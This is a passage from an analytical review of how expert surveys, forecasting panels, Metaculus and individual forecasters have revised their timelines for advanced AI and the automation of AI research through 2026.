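Adamczewski recommends reporting a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and showing how much respondents disagreed. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. Because they disagreed so much, the combined median is weak evidence of what a typical AI researcher believes.

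### How quickly researchers change their minds

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022, a period that included GPT-3 and the rise of large language models. It then became 13 years earlier in the roughly 16 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had expanded its survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the new venues answered much like those from the old ones, so most of the shift was probably a real change in opinion.

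It is less clear what the researchers had changed their minds about. The expected dates for the 32 tasks that were identical in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the jump looks more like a change in the general mood about AI than many smaller revisions added together. It also brought the forecast back in line with *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which surveyed other groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, using a different definition, and got a median of 2040 to 2050.

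AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the researchers' median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd adds that AI appears to have solved one of them in September 2026, when OpenAI released a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. AI also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, in November.

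A median of 2054 allows for some chance of success by 2026, so early success doesn't prove the forecast unreasonable. But the forecast had been moving in the wrong direction. In 2023 the date was about 2050, so it moved roughly four years later in a year of rapid progress. (Only about 250 people answered each task question in 2023, and some of the movement may be noise.)

In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers about 39 tasks, and they expected this one to take the longest, 27 years. They expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to write a high-quality machine learning paper in 19. They also expected this task to take three years longer than HLMI, which they put at 24 years. Researchers evidently judged how hard a problem would be for AI by how hard it is for the best human mathematicians.

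AI reached this mathematics milestone about 28 years before the median date, but subtracting as many years from the HLMI date would be a mistake. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check a proof, whereas HLMI includes physical work and many tasks where success is hard to measure. Still, the mathematics result is a reason not to use these surveys to rule out early dates.

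### Two forecasting panels

Panels recruit fewer people than surveys and ask more of them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts, writing down their reasons and trying to persuade one another, with rewards for accuracy and good arguments. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022. Hadshar (2023) published the timeline results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* in July 2023, too late for Epoch's review.

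The main AGI question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%, but there were only five of them.

These forecasts could have changed the review's conclusion that the judgments largely agreed, if they had been available. Giving the superforecasters a fifth of the weight would have lowered the combined probability for 2050 from 57% to about 49%. Samotsvety's members also had strong forecasting records, and three months later they put AGI by 2030 at 31%. They used a different definition, but that seems very unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference between the two groups. Forecasters with good records on questions that resolve within a year or two can evidently still disagree widely about AGI.

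The tournament's superforecasters also gave different answers depending on how the question was worded. Their median date for "advanced AI", a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests, was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. Their 3.75% for TAI by 2070 referred to economic growth above 15% in a year, yet they gave the same growth only a 3% chance by 2100. The second probability should be at least as high as the first, because growth by 2070 would also count by 2100. Months of discussion and rewards for accuracy had not made their forecasts consistent, though the follow-up survey offered no such rewards.

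The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026. Here AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panel agrees that it exists.

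This definition is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways, since it leaves out physical work and lets the machine cost more than a person. But the system has to be on sale and succeed in every such occupation, and most of the panel has to agree that it has, which could take years if the evidence is disputed.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These years leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century, so they are earlier than ordinary medians. For the experts, 80% of 50% is only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the ordinary median would fall in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.)

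Another question in the same survey comes closer to TAI as the review defined it. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave the top two levels a 35% probability. The review's combined judgments imply a little over 40% for TAI by the same year, so the panel was somewhat more cautious than the 2022 forecasters, even after more than three years of fast progress.

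LEAP surveys the same people over time, and they have revised their views slowly. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rating on Silver's scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

Short-term forecasts show more directly whether that caution is justified. LEAP asked experts to forecast the time horizon measured by METR, an independent AI evaluator. This is the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute later noted that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a time horizon of 3.1 hours. Most of the increase that the experts expected by December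 had happened before the survey closed.

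## Forecasting platforms, forecasting teams and individual forecasters

The other four judgment-based forecasts held 92% of the weight in their group, so they largely determined the median of 2045. Most of the people who made them now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did in 2022, although some moved to later dates during 2025 before returning to earlier ones.

### Metaculus

Metaculus lets anyone make forecasts and combines them. The review gives a median of 2039, based on 314 people's forecasts for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). To qualify, a single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, average 90% on exam questions from dozens of subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

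80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a later review of expert forecasts, criticizes this definition as too strict, because an AI could do most remote jobs and still fail the car test, and too lax, because an AI could pass all four tests and still be unable to manage a long project or come up with a new scientific idea. Metaculus also has an easier question without the robotics, Anthony's (2020) *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

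The table follows the harder question. The reference site Longterm Wiki kept the copies from February and March 2026.

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2039 | not given | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | Anthony |
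| February 2026 | April 2033 | not given | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | September 2032 | not given | Longterm Wiki |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |

The median moved about nine years earlier between October 2022 and February 2025. In October 2025 it was three years later than it had been in February, but it then moved most of the way back. 80,000 Hours notes that the median was 50 years away as recently as 2020, so the long-run movement is clearly towards earlier dates, but extrapolating it in February 2025 would have given a wrong prediction for the rest of that year.

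Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls how pessimistic people were in October 2025. AI agents seemed too unreliable to use, and the public saw GPT-5 as a flop even though it fit the existing trend. The mood reversed in December, when programmers found that agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 could finish large projects alone. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 benchmarks, had been rising at about the same fast rate since September 2024. It seems that AGI timelines lengthened and then shortened again more because of mood than because of any change in the measured pace of progress.

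The platform's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. In July 2026 the median for weakly general AI was September 2027, and the median time from there to superintelligence was 28 months. Adding the two gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the harder AGI question, even though a superintelligent system should be able to pass that question's four tests. Adding medians gives only an approximate date, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for AGI. Still, the same calculation in October 2025 put superintelligence almost three years before AGI. Some forecasters answering the AGI question may be thinking mainly about the model car, or about how long it will take someone to run the tests.

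In 2023, Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The question was still open in July 2026.

Forecasts can depend more on who makes them than on the definition used. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a median of 2060, 21 years later than the review's Metaculus figure of 2039, although both forecasts used the same four tests and date from the same autumn. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. That wouldn't make their forecasts wrong, but adding more forecasters wouldn't remove the selection bias.

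### Samotsvety and its members

Samotsvety updated its forecast at Epoch's request, and the update mattered to the review's result because the forecast had a weight of 0.40. In September 2022 the team gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. In January 2023 its median was 2041, so it put the chance by late 2042 above 50%. Samotsvety described the old figures as "a bit lower", which understates the change. By a rough calculation, the median of the five judgments would have been about 2050 instead of 2045 with the September figures.

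The team said its forecasters had spent more time on the question, including on whether they mostly heard arguments from one side. They had also used the latest AI systems and seen what other people were building with them. Some members still gave substantial weight to Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors, but the team had started to consider directly how AI would progress over the coming years and how likely a slowdown or a war over Taiwan was. Epoch AI also thought this move from the outside view to the inside view was a large part of the explanation.

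Nearly the same people took part in both forecasts, so the change of method moved the date by many years within four months. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two forecasts, but the team's stated reasons were mostly about how to weigh evidence. The team's forecasting record could not show which method was better, because most of its questions were about geopolitics and technology and resolved within 12 months. The eight members' medians ranged from 2034 to 2060.

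Two Samotsvety forecasters have since published much earlier dates through other groups. Eli Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. 80,000 Hours reports that the scenario's forecast put the chance of superhuman coders arriving in 2027 at roughly 25%. Nuño Sempere helped to found Sentinel, a group that forecasts global catastrophes. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (November 2026) reported that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Superhuman AI is harder to achieve than passing Samotsvety's Turing test, so the change from 2043 to 2028 probably understates how much these forecasters have shortened their timelines.

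### Cotra and Karnofsky

Cotra arrived at a median of 2040 by adjusting the biological anchors model. By 2022 Cotra had lowered the threshold for what counts as transformative and become more confident that scaling up deep learning would reach it.

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert 24 hours, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. METR's estimate was then about five hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader. That estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra gave up the January forecast and guessed more than 100 hours.

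The post gives no new median for transformative AI. It gives a 10% chance that AI research will be fully automated during 2026 and a much higher chance that this will happen in the following three to five years. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with the 2022 forecast of a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, unless one expects a long delay between automating AI research and transforming the economy. Cotra added that no solid trend remained that could rule out automation soon. Wiblin quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who made almost the same point in March 2026 and called timelines of one to four years consistent with existing trends.

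The stretched-out curve for Karnofsky was Epoch's second attempt. Epoch first treated "more than 10%" by 2036 as exactly 10%, until a reader pointed out that this was bound to make the curve too low. The reader suggested leaving that figure out and checking afterwards that the result for 2036 was above 10%. The second curve is so far above 10% in 2036 that it may well be too high.

### How independent the forecasts were

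Another reader objected that the forecasters had influenced one another. Karnofsky and Cotra, then colleagues at Open Philanthropy, had talked at length, and the forecasters at Metaculus and Samotsvety had already taken the models into account, especially biological anchors. Cotra had also used judgment to weight the six anchors, so even that model partly reflected Cotra's opinion. The reader saw "a severe echo chamber effect" and therefore gave more weight to outside-view models.

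There is other evidence of overlap. Samotsvety built its definition of AGI on a Metaculus question, and most of its members had at least read Joe Carlsmith's report on AI risk. Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review. Epoch AI noticed that staff who trusted biological anchors also tended to trust Cotra's personal forecast.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter. The geometric mean of odds is a weighted average of log-odds. If the five forecasts are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the average is as reliable as this number of independent forecasts:

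1 / (S + ρ(1 − S))

S is the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.26 here. The five forecasts are equivalent to 3.8 independent ones if their errors are uncorrelated, or to 1.6 if the errors have a correlation of, for illustration, 0.5.

The close agreement between the judgments was weaker evidence than it looked, but that doesn't tell us whether their dates were too early or too late. Anyone who relied on biological anchors started from a date that was too late, whereas the reader worried that the group had talked itself into early dates.

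### Kokotajlo and the forecast for 2027

Epoch left out Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast because it was less fully explained. Kokotajlo expected AGI much sooner than the forecasters in the review. Epoch applied this standard somewhat unevenly, since it included Karnofsky's forecast while noting that his piece was less about modelling timelines than about whether such modelling was useful.

Kokotajlo has since explained his forecasts at length. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. Like Metaculus's, they first moved to later dates. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, largely because it assumed smaller speed-ups before that point.

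In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reversed part of this in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling faster, every four months by Kokotajlo's new estimate instead of every five and a half. The other was that Kokotajlo now thought AI could replace software engineers once it could reliably complete one-year tasks, rather than three-year tasks. At a steady four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

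In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows what length of task would amount to full automation, or whether any finite length would. They added two measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

The November update changed much more. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had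 given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Their main evidence was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8 is about 1.7). Under their fastest model in August, the chance of a factor that large by November was less than 4%.

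The group then extended several trends. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated also point to late 2027, and employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up point to mid-2028. Finally, the group kept only the runs of its existing model that reproduced the factor of 1.7, and the median among them was February 2027.

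These methods agree fairly well, but they share most of their evidence, which comes from one company over a short period. The February 2027 date is also weak because it relies on unusual runs of a model that had just made a bad prediction. Selecting among runs can't fix a model whose structure is wrong. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

### Doubts about 2027

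Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that much of the acceleration may come from extra computation. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as a major cause, but did not rule out faster growth in experimental computation. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the usual growth of experimental computation speeds up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

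Tadepalli also doubts the employees' estimates. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported speed-ups of as much as 12 times. Even a factor of seven would imply that the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their computation, which implies a factor of only about 1.3. (OpenAI asked them to compare its newest AI with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so 1.3 understates the full effect. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be higher.)

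METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, and a superhuman AI researcher would not by itself be transformative AI. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field, because the data needed in other fields may be slow to collect. Wiblin had raised related doubts in July. Nobody outside the companies knows whether training AI on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, also makes it much better at messy work like running a small business. A shortage of computation could also hold back a company that had automated all its researchers. Even so, Wiblin's timeline had shortened by about a year during 2026, and Wiblin now considered the full automation of AI research plausible in 2028.

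Other sceptics of the November forecast disagree with it less than one might expect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, worries that some people are overreacting, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%.

Epoch wrote in 2023 that it hoped to revisit the review's forecasts, but in August 2026 its page still gave the 2023 figures. Ege Erdil, who used to work at Epoch, debated Kokotajlo in November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that rapidly accelerating AI progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, five years earlier than the review's combined judgments for transformative AI, although full automation is arguably a harder milestone.

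### Who underestimated progress

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they had passed that figure by July.

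Todd traces the errors to two causes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged the shape of the curve. A benchmark score that doubles from 2% to 4% is more likely to rise later from 10% to 20% than from 10% to 12%, so progress can be fast even when scores are low.

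*AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting progress that was too fast, but it came closer than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later data raised this to about 75%. Yet even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

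Most of these forecasts are about benchmarks and the revenue of AI companies, and mathematics and coding are the areas where AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Those economic effects are closer to the review's subject than any benchmark score.
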